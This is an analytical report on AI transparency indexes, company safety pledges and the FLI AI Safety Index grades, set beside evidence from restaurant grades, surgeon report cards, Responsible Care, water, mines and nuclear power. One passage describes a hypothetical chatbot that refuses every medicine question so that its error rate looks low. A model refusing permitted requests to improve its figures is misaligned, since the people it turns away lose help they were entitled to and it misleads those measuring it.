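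The most important gap for safety is in reporting harm. Companies report cases of child sexual abuse material and some security incidents, but Partnership on AI found that the public doesn't know how common other kinds of misuse are. To test whether a new safeguard had reduced fraud, for example, a researcher would need fraud figures from before and after the company introduced it.

Partnership on AI also argues that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. The Frontier Model Forum's confidential exchange and the unpublished rules of the US government's framework fit this pattern. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they were much more open with customers than they could be in public.

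The transparency index counts only public information, so if companies replace public disclosure with private disclosure, their scores will fall even when a regulator or customer learns more. The switch could be good for safety if the regulator acts on what it learns, but the public couldn't tell whether it had acted.

However, an increase in private disclosure doesn't show that companies are substituting it for public disclosure. A company might give a regulator details of an attack that it would never have published. It would be better evidence if a company stopped publishing something, such as its number of serious incidents, when it started sending the same information to a regulator. Neither measure tracks this. The companies in the index mostly gave competition, security or a lack of data as their reasons for not disclosing.

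Neither measure appears to have a newer edition as of early December 2026. The next transparency index will be harder to interpret as a test of public scoring, because EU law now requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Wan and colleagues expect this to raise scores, so an increase on the training-data indicators would mostly be evidence of the law's effect.

### A stronger test of the index

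The simplest improvement would be to rescore the companies' 2024 disclosures with the 2025 indicators. If Meta's 2024 disclosures earned 40 points under the new rules, for example, about 20 of its 29 lost points would come from stricter scoring and nine from Meta disclosing less. Keeping a larger core of unchanged indicators would make such comparisons easier in future.

AI could reduce the work of collecting this information. In 2025 the researchers built an AI agent to search for information about the six companies that hadn't sent reports. For the average company, it found additional information on 13 indicators and missed information that people had found on eight. People still had to check its work because it sometimes returned irrelevant material.

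Rescoring would show whether disclosure had changed, but not whether the index had caused the change. For that, the researchers would need a comparison group. There are too few major developers to divide them randomly into scored and unscored groups, but the researchers could divide the indicators instead:

| Group of indicators | Already public at the start | Public a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers ask the company and publish its score | 40% | 55% |
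| Researchers ask the company but keep its score private | 40% | 50% |
| Researchers do neither, and only search public documents | 40% | 42% |

In this invented example, disclosure would have risen by two points anyway. Asking companies adds eight points, and publishing the score adds another five. The researchers would have to tell companies in advance which scores they would publish, and search every group's public documents in the same way.

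Under this design, a company with a small policy team might neglect other questions to answer the scored ones, which would make the index look more effective than it was. The researchers could detect this by checking whether disclosure in the third group fell. They would also have to keep closely related indicators in the same group, since a company that calculates its energy use can easily estimate its carbon emissions.

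To test whether disclosure lasts, researchers could record what each company publishes about its next model before anyone asks. This would reveal lapses such as the missing energy figure for AI21 Labs's newer model. They could start with Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares what AI companies disclose from one model to the next.

Interviews with AI developers could help explain the results. Bommasani and colleagues describe a study by Lauren Kogen of an index that ranked 26 technology companies on privacy and free expression. Kogen read the index's internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced companies. Researchers could similarly ask AI developers who decided to stop publishing a particular figure, and whether anyone mentioned the score in the discussion.

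## Whether graded companies kept their safety promises

AI companies have made many safety promises since 2023, and several groups have checked whether they kept them. Leading developers have mostly kept the promises that only required them to publish a document. But the four companies with the best grades have all weakened or dropped a more demanding promise, to stop development if a model became too dangerous. Some practices improved after outsiders began grading them, though a new law or an incident usually explains the improvement at least as well.

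### The 2023 White House pledges

Fifteen companies made eight pledges to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The pledges included having outsiders test their models, protecting model weights from theft and labeling AI-generated images. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept these pledges by the end of 2024.

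They divided the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledges' own wording. A company earned a point only if its own publications showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, compared with 89% for the 2025 transparency index. The vague wording of the pledges caused much of the disagreement.

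The average score was 52%, according to the abstract that Wang and colleagues published.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The six highest-scoring companies are the members of the Frontier Model Forum. This doesn't show that membership made them more careful, because some of the pledges make little sense for companies that don't build models, and large developers publish more documents where researchers can find evidence.

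Some of the points are also weak evidence that a company kept its promises. Eight companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated content even though they don't make image or audio models. Without those points, the average would be about 49%. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. Only Google and Inflection, and not the top scorer OpenAI, earned the point for giving their trust and safety teams enough authority or resources.

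The lowest average score was 17%, for protecting model weights. Companies may have protected their weights without publishing evidence of it. Only one of the eight pledges was about public reporting, so they had not promised to publish evidence for the other seven, and a detailed description of a company's defences could help a thief.

A company's silence about a practice is stronger evidence that it lacks the practice when companies that have it usually publicise it. Suppose 10 of the 16 companies have a programme to catch employees who try to steal models, but only one mentions it in public. Nine of the 15 silent companies (60%) would have a programme, only slightly less than the 63% of all 16. Now suppose 10 companies pay outsiders to report flaws in their models, and nine of them advertise this because outsiders need to know about the reward to respond to it. Only one of the seven silent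 companies (14%) would offer such rewards.

In the study, Anthropic was the only company that mentioned a programme against insider threats, and half of the companies scored zero on rewarding outside reports. The zero scores are much better evidence that companies hadn't done what they promised.

A high score doesn't show that the pledges changed anything, because a company may have done the same things without them. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. The companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 could publish such reports.

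### The Seoul promise

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that twelve had done so and that six other signatories had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute looked again at two of the six, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), and found that neither had published a framework.

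Besides producing a document, the signatories had promised to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and make it possible to tell whether a model had crossed one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

Many of the published frameworks are too vague for anyone to judge whether the company kept its promises. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because they relied on words such as "severe" without explaining what would count. But ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on describing how they decide whether to release a model.

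Stelling and colleagues' 65 criteria go beyond what the companies pledged in Seoul, so the scores don't measure how much of that pledge each company kept. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

A company can also publish a framework and later weaken it. Stelling and colleagues followed two companies that revised theirs in 2025:

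| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside testers will test its safeguards | No commitment to outside tests of safeguards |
| xAI | It will notify law enforcement "immediately" | It "may" notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | One threshold is AI that greatly speeds up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | The threshold has no number |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils oversee decisions | An "appropriate governance function" does so |

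They found no clear justification for these changes. The companies may have learned that their first versions were unworkable, and their actual practices could have stayed the same or improved. But xAI's timing looks bad. Its draft framework of February 2025 included thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out.

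### Late and missing system cards

Grok 4 also came out without a system card, although xAI's framework had promised to share test results. xAI published the card about six weeks later. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first card about three weeks later. Google had called the March release experimental, which shows how a company can make it unclear when a card is due.

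A late card is less useful because people are already using the model by the time an outside expert can notice that the company skipped an important test.

The record is better for more recent models. OpenAI and Anthropic published cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Meta, which never published a technical report for Llama 4, produced a safety and preparedness report for its 2026 model Muse Spark. In its new framework, Meta promises a similar report for every frontier release "in a timely manner" but gives no deadline. California's reporting law now requires some of this information, so the improvement may not be voluntary.

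### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers a wider range of conduct. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. They then gave the evidence to seven outside experts.

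The experts gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. The institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and so on), averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score for each company.

Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. Suppose a company's whistleblowing policy deserves a B (3 points) but its treatment of actual whistleblowers deserves an F (0 points). An expert who gives the policy 80% of the weight would score the company 2.4, a C+, while one who gives it 20% would score it 0.6, an F. The experts had a similar problem with Meta, which had a reasonable policy but enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed.

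### The 2026 grades

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | 2026 score | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

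(One passage in the 2026 index gives OpenAI a C+, but a C fits its score.)

OpenAI's fall from C+ to C may mean very little, because it missed a C+ by 0.02 points. xAI's fall was larger. The lowest possible D is 1.0, so its score must have dropped by at least 0.35 points if the grade boundaries stayed the same. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, partly because xAI and Z.ai fell. It had also run more tests and published a more detailed framework.

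The two editions aren't fully comparable because the institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel. The indicator on incidents probably counted against xAI, because the experts cited reports that Grok had generated child sexual abuse material on a large scale. For the first time since the index began, xAI also didn't answer the survey, so it lost a chance to describe practices that outsiders can't see.

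The survey can uncover weak practices too. OpenAI was the only company that explained when outside testing took place relative to its own use of a model. It said that outside testers had finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. This disclosure is useful, but it gave the experts something to criticise, while companies that said nothing avoided the same criticism.

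Every company got its lowest grade, or tied for its lowest, on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems at least as capable as people. No company did better than a D+ in that domain. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. A reader who thinks these risks are exaggerated could ignore that domain, which would make Anthropic's overall grade about a B− and leave the top four companies in the same order.

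Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, even though the businesses using those models can add their own safety controls. This is a fair objection to some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

### Retreats from promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. The companies' frameworks support this, although the changes differ:

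- Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it turned its strictest measures into recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. It can now justify going ahead partly by comparing its risks with those of competitors. If that comparison plays a major role, its board and an independent trust must approve.
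- OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets it adjust its safeguards in response to other developers' models. It must acknowledge this publicly, keep the overall risk of severe harm from rising, and remain more protective than the others.
- Google DeepMind's third framework allows it to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when it decides on a release. Stelling and colleagues found no such provision in the second.
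- Meta's framework of April 2026 lets two senior executives ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve a release. The institute's summary of their options doesn't include stopping development.

OpenAI's retreat is only partial, because the same framework still calls for halting development at the "Critical" level. GPT-6 Astra reached that level for cybersecurity. If the April 2025 rules still applied, OpenAI kept its promise only if its tighter safeguards were ready before development continued, which outsiders can't easily check.

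The main argument for these changes is that a company achieves little by stopping alone. If a careful developer pauses while its rivals carry on, the danger remains and less careful companies gain customers and influence. Anthropic explained its decision publicly and at length. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But none of them offered to go first, and they want leading developers in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify.

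Stelling and colleagues warn that companies could lower their standards together if each one measures its risk against the others'. Suppose four companies release models one after another, and each adds 10% to the existing risk. Every company can truthfully call its own contribution small, but total risk has grown by 46% (1.1^4 = 1.46). OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise would prevent this, if anyone could measure overall risk accurately enough to enforce it.

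The changes are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company can't keep below its thresholds. The promise had no exception for what competitors were doing.

Anthropic's new policy promises less than before about when the company will stop, but it adds some reporting. The company promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, and to get an outside review if it removes important information from a report on a highly capable model.

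### Whether grading caused improvements

Several companies have changed something that outside graders were looking at. In each case there is another plausible cause:

| Change | Date | Another likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI update their public whistleblowing policies | January and February 2026 | California's law |
| Meta drafts rules for reporting AI risks internally | Under way in June 2026 | California's law |
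| Anthropic defines large-scale harm in numbers | December 2025 | California's law |
| Meta publishes a fuller safety framework | April 2026 | Laws in California and the EU |
| xAI publishes the standing instructions it gives Grok | 2025 | Two incidents in which someone changed them without permission |

Whistleblowing policies are the most promising evidence that grading may have changed what companies do. The AI Safety Index scores companies on whether they publish these policies, and by June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had done so. Google DeepMind and Meta gave details of theirs in the survey. But a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, which could explain why Anthropic and OpenAI updated their policies early that year.

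The wording of Meta's planned rules strongly suggests that the California law influenced them. The rules cover any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, a phrase that also appears in the law. Anthropic's definition of large-scale harm also uses the law's figures, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The index's experts had wanted measurable thresholds too, but hadn't proposed these numbers.

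Outside pressure can change a company's plans when someone has the power to enforce it, which the publishers of a scorecard do not. In 2025 OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control over the business. Critics had asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and those officials could have challenged the plan in court.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. More companies answer the survey now than when it began, which suggests that some care about the index. But Tegmark has an interest in the index's success, and the Axios article gives no example of a practice that changed.

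Graders can also mistake an old promise for a new one. Anthropic's 2026 policy promises a yearly outside review of whether the company follows its own procedures, and the Future of Life Institute lists this as a positive change. But Stelling and colleagues had already found the same promise in the May 2025 version. Anyone counting improvements after grading would need to check whether each one already appeared in earlier documents.

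As with the transparency index, there is no good comparison group, because the leading developers all receive grades. The closest substitute is to split the twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study:

| Companies | Average framework score | Average score on governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 34% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | 19% | 14% |
| Seven companies that the AI Safety Index doesn't grade | 15% | 20% |

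The five graded companies have better frameworks on average than the ungraded companies, as we would expect if grading worked. But Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of the gap, and the other three do worse on governance than the ungraded companies. The graded companies also have more money and get more attention from journalists and lawmakers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of grades.

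The six companies that broke their promise to publish a framework offer a slightly better test, because the index grades only two of them, Mistral and Z.ai. If grading has a strong effect, those two should publish frameworks sooner than the other four, but neither had published one by June 2026. If Mistral does publish one soon, the reason may be the EU code, which it has signed and which requires a framework.

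## What disclosure did in other industries

Researchers who study restaurants, hospitals, chemical plants and mines can count illnesses, deaths, emissions and injuries. They can often also compare places with and without public reporting, which nobody can yet do for AI developers. They have found that public reporting changed what customers buy and how companies behave, but also led surgeons to avoid very sick patients. Later researchers have cast serious doubt on its most famous success.

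### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within a month Los Angeles County had voted to put hygiene grades in restaurant windows, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors start at 100 points and deduct some for each violation, such as five for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches. A score of 90 or more earns an A, one in the 80s earns a B, and one in the 70s earns a C. Restaurants that score below 70 get a card showing their score.

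Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants in Los Angeles County from 1996 to 1998, using inspection results, tax records of their sales, and hospital admissions from across California. Some cities in the county began requiring restaurants to post their hygiene grade cards months later than others. Until a city did so, inspectors still gave its restaurants grade cards, but owners could choose whether to post them. This allowed a comparison of compulsory and voluntary posting.

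| Estimated effect of the grade cards | Compulsory posting | Voluntary posting |
|---|---|---|
| Average inspection score | Up 5.3% | Up 3.9% |
| Sales of a restaurant with an A | Up 5.7% | Up 3.3% |
| Hospital admissions for food-related illness | Down 20% | Down 13% |

Before restaurants posted hygiene grade cards, their sales didn't respond to changes in their hygiene scores. When posting was compulsory, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year to an average restaurant, while a B raised sales by only 0.7% and a C lowered them by 1%. Customers evidently acted on the grades, which gave owners a reason to clean up.

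Part of the rise in scores probably came from lenient grading. After the cards appeared, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest A. Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were overlooking occasional violations to spare restaurants a B. They therefore needed the hospital data to show that kitchens had really become cleaner.

The table is weak support for voluntary AI reporting, even though voluntary posting looks almost as effective in it as compulsory posting. Most of the cities made posting compulsory within a year, so owners may have cleaned up in advance. Customers also seem to have assumed that a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection, so a restaurant could hide a B without raising much suspicion. Restaurants also chose only whether to display the card. A county inspector still inspected and scored them and issued the card in a standard format,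 whereas AI developers usually choose and score their own tests.

*Incomplete Disclosure* studied a voluntary system of official restaurant grades and found that the better A restaurants often didn't post their grades, while weaker A restaurants and stronger B restaurants posted theirs to stand out. A restaurant with an excellent reputation may see no need to post its grade. This is another reason why unravelling, in which buyers' suspicion of silence pushes firms to disclose, can be incomplete.

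### Did the grades prevent food poisoning?

Jin and Leslie's finding that hospital admissions fell by 20% was very influential. Nearly 30 places around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that people cited the figure in 61% of the policy debates it identified. Ho and colleagues had planned to use hospital admissions in their own trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, but the numbers varied too much to detect even a 20% effect. They went back to the Los Angeles data to find out why.

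They extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law. The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit southern California in the years just before restaurant grading began. Investigators traced much of it to contaminated eggs from a single large ranch, and egg producers responded with testing and vaccination. Salmonella was already declining when grading started, and it declined at least as much in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants.

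| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998, the first year of grade cards in Los Angeles | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including northern areas that the outbreak had missed. When Ho and colleagues applied the same method to the other southern counties, they found an apparent effect of about the same size, even though none of them had changed its grading policy.

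They also found a mistake in the original equation. Jin and Leslie used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a second comparison, because cleaner restaurants shouldn't affect them. The estimate should therefore be:

effect = (*F*₁ − *F*₂) − (*D*₁ − *D*₂)

Here *F* is the change in admissions for food-related illness, *D* is the change for other digestive illness, 1 is Los Angeles and 2 is the comparison area. The changes are in logarithms, so −0.19 means a fall of about 17%. With the rest of southern California as the comparison area, the result is close to zero:

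(−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01

The original equation gave *F*₂ and *D*₂ the same value, although food-related illness was falling and other digestive illness was rising. Using the average of the two trends, −0.05, for both produces a large effect from the same data:

(−0.20 + 0.05) − (0.09 + 0.05) = −0.29

The grades may still have affected illness. The corrected estimate for compulsory posting is zero, but with a standard error of 0.10, it is compatible with anything from an 18% fall to a 22% rise. A few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, and Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader concluded in a summary of the work that sounder methods couldn't detect even substantial effects.

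In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) argued that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to central and northern California. They conceded that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene across the region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and that the decline began in 1994. They added that any effect should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually, but admissions fell everywhere at once. The outbreak explains the decline more convincingly than the grades do.

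The dispute didn't cover the scores or the sales, so the Los Angeles grades are still fairly good evidence that simple public information can change what customers do, and some evidence that it changes what businesses do. However, they are poor evidence that it reduces illness.

Grades can also be unreliable. Ho's earlier *Fudging the Nudge* studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places and found problems with how grading worked in practice. In New York, inspectors scored so differently that a restaurant's grade depended partly on who inspected it.

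### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published rates for both hospitals and surgeons that November. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but doctors can often see signs of danger that aren't in the records. A surgeon could therefore improve their published death rate by turning away patients who were sicker than their records showed.

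Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this in the records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. They compared the trend in New York and Pennsylvania with the trend in other states, and used a patient's hospital costs in the previous year as a measure of illness. They studied both bypass patients and heart attack patients, which was useful because surgeons usually plan bypass operations in advance and can decline a patient, while hospitals have to take almost everyone who arrives with a heart attack.

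After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere, by about 4% to 5% on measures of earlier hospital use, but heart attack patients did not. This strongly suggests that surgeons were choosing healthier patients, and 63% of cardiac surgeons in one survey admitted to doing so because of the report cards.

One benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* suggests may be better equipped for difficult cases. But Dranove and colleagues found that the extra bypass operations went to healthier patients and that treatment often started later. Overall, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients, so they concluded that the report cards had harmed patients, at least in the short run.

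Earlier studies had credited New York's report card with dramatic improvements, mostly because they looked only at patients who had surgery. The death rate among those patients can fall while more people die overall. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients. Surgery kills 2% of the 800 healthier ones and 10% of the 200 sickest, but 20% of the sickest will die without it. If the hospital stops operating on the sickest, its surgical death rate falls from 3.6% to 2%, while total deaths rise from 36 to 56.

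| | The hospital operates on everyone | It turns away the 200 sickest |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1,000 | 800 |
| Deaths after surgery | 36 | 16 |
| Published death rate | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Deaths among patients it turned away | 0 | 40 |
| Total deaths | 36 | 56 |

The study ended about two years after Pennsylvania's first report, so it can't show what happened once hospitals had time to improve. Dranove and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that some New York hospitals improved. Patients' previous hospital costs are also a rough measure of how ill they are.

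AI developers can choose easier cases in a similar way. A chatbot that refuses every question about medicines will make very few medical mistakes, but some of the people it turns away will get worse advice elsewhere. To judge the effect on the public, researchers would have to follow everyone who asked, including those who got no answer.

### The chemical industry's voluntary programme

Responsible Care resembles voluntary AI reporting more closely than either of these schemes does. American chemical companies started it in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most of the public didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so one company's accident damaged them all.

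Their trade association required its members to join the programme. The programme's codes covered more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets for cutting pollution. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the results to the association. The association didn't require outside checks and had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, could compare members with non-members because federal law already required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. The study covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of product.

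Companies with worse emissions than similar firms were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis of whether companies changed after joining or leaving. King and Lenox found no sign that the programme made companies cleaner, but their results don't establish that it made them dirtier.

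The comparison group was essential because toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during the study. An association that published only its members' emissions could therefore have presented the programme as a great success.

Membership may have worked partly as insurance, because a company under pressure could point to the programme as evidence of its good intentions, and outsiders had trouble telling which companies were making an effort. Companies can also rely on a reputation that others maintain. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that franchised restaurants tended to rely on their chain's reputation in this way.

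In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants owned by non-members. They tried to adjust for dirtier companies being more likely to join. Their data came from the years before the programme required outside certification.

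The industry did tighten the programme. Its representative said in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added compulsory security measures with outside verification. King was later more positive, reporting in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that members had become more likely to use environmental management systems that were reducing toxic waste. This fits the idea that verification helps, but other parts of the programme changed too.

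King also found in later research that Responsible Care had raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern. Barnett and King found that it had reduced the spread of reputational damage from members to the rest of the industry. A voluntary scheme can therefore be worth joining for reasons that have little to do with pollution, so a company's enthusiasm for one is weak evidence that it reduces harm.

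### Drinking water and mines

The evidence is more encouraging when a law requires publication and regulators already collect the data. A 1996 change to American law required water suppliers to give their customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead, in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts, where the larger ones had to mail the report to customers. They estimated that the mailing requirement cut total violations by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

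These effects are large for a leaflet, but some of the fall could come from changes in how suppliers tested, because they take their own water samples.

Mine safety offers a cleaner test of the effect of added publicity, because American regulators had long posted mines' safety records on a website. A 2010 law then required companies registered with the financial regulator to include the records in their financial reports. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Hans Christensen and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners didn't have to file such reports. Safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13%, while productivity fell by roughly 1%.

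Reported injuries fell, and so did citations. Because government inspectors issue the citations, this suggests that mines became safer and did not just report fewer injuries. The most likely explanation is that investors and managers paid more attention once the records were in a document they already read. This is relevant to AI because a developer can publish a result on page 150 of a system card that few buyers will open.

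### Confidential grades in nuclear power

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It inspects plants and tells company chiefs how theirs compare with others, but it doesn't make the results public. In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees argued that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents.

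King and Lenox used Rees's account to explain why this worked better than Responsible Care. There were fewer companies to watch, and regulation limited competition between them. The industry also had what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Twice, the institute gave its assessment of a plant to the commission, which could carry out its own inspection. In one of those cases, the commission ordered a shutdown.

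The evidence from nuclear power is weaker than that from water or mines, because every American nuclear operator belongs to the institute, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the commission was tightening its own rules in the same period. Still, the case suggests that confidential comparison can work when someone inspects the members and a regulator backs the inspectors. The Frontier Model Forum also works confidentially, but its public accounts describe members exchanging information, not inspecting one another.

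### What separated success from failure

| Case | Who measured | Who could act on the result | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | County inspectors | Customers, and the county, which could close a restaurant | Higher scores; no reliable evidence of less illness |
| Heart surgery | State agencies, using clinical records | Patients and the doctors who refer them | Surgeons chose healthier patients; worse health in the short run |
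| Responsible Care, early years | The companies themselves | The trade association, which expelled nobody | No better than non-members |
| Drinking water | Suppliers, under federal rules | Customers and regulators | Fewer violations |
| Mines | Government inspectors, and companies for injuries | Investors and regulators | Fewer citations and injuries |
| Nuclear power | The industry's institute | Other operators and the regulator | Probably safer, but with no comparison group |

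Six cases can't establish a general law, but the most successful schemes among them used a measure that was easy to understand and close to the harm, such as health violations in drinking water or injuries in mines. Responsible Care instead measured progress in adopting management practices, and a company could make that progress without cutting its emissions.

For disclosure to change behavior, someone also has to notice the result and care about it. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment in which San Francisco's restaurant scores appeared on the review website Yelp. People's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. A prominent warning for the worst restaurants cut intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second one.

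Independent measurement is expensive. Los Angeles inspectors made about 75,000 inspections in 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, so the inspections cost more than the grade cards in restaurant windows. Without inspections, restaurants would have graded themselves and could have inflated their grades.

Responsible Care and the nuclear institute's programme differ most clearly on sanctions. Both were industry programmes whose members shared a reputation, but only the nuclear institute was backed by a regulator that could shut a member down. King and Lenox suggested that industry programmes may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and don't compete with it.

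The heart surgery reports show that these conditions may not be enough. A state agency published a simple count of deaths, but the scheme still went wrong because surgeons could improve their figures by avoiding difficult cases. A good measure also has to be hard to improve in this way.

### Which conditions AI reporting meets

AI reporting includes some simple measures that track harm fairly directly, mainly for everyday problems, such as the share of voters who get a wrong registration deadline from a chatbot. A refusal rate is less direct, because its relation to harm depends on what the model refused and what the person did next. Whether a developer has a safety framework is less direct still, and many indicators on AI scorecards resemble Responsible Care's list of practices.

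A single grade for AI safety would also combine risks that matter to different people. A hospital might worry about leaked records, and a government about biological weapons. Leslie, one of the economists behind the restaurant study, warned of a similar problem with grading health insurance plans in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2005). Some patients want the cheapest plan and others the best care, so one grade can't serve both, and insurers might change their behaviour to suit the grade.

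Diners in Los Angeles who avoided restaurants with a C hygiene grade were protecting themselves. Business customers also have reason to act on some AI risks, but less reason to act on catastrophic ones, which mostly threaten other people.

Developers run most of the tests in their system cards themselves, so most of the measurement isn't independent. The G7 questionnaire is especially similar to the early Responsible Care programme because both rely on companies' unverified reports about themselves.

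Voluntary schemes can impose few sanctions. Neither the OECD nor the Future of Life Institute can fine a developer or stop a release. Developers can also improve their figures by avoiding difficult cases, as the surgeons did.

Judged by these conditions, voluntary AI reporting looks more like early Responsible Care than like the mine-safety rule. We should therefore expect it to change developers' practices modestly where customers can see and feel the harm, and less elsewhere.

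### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

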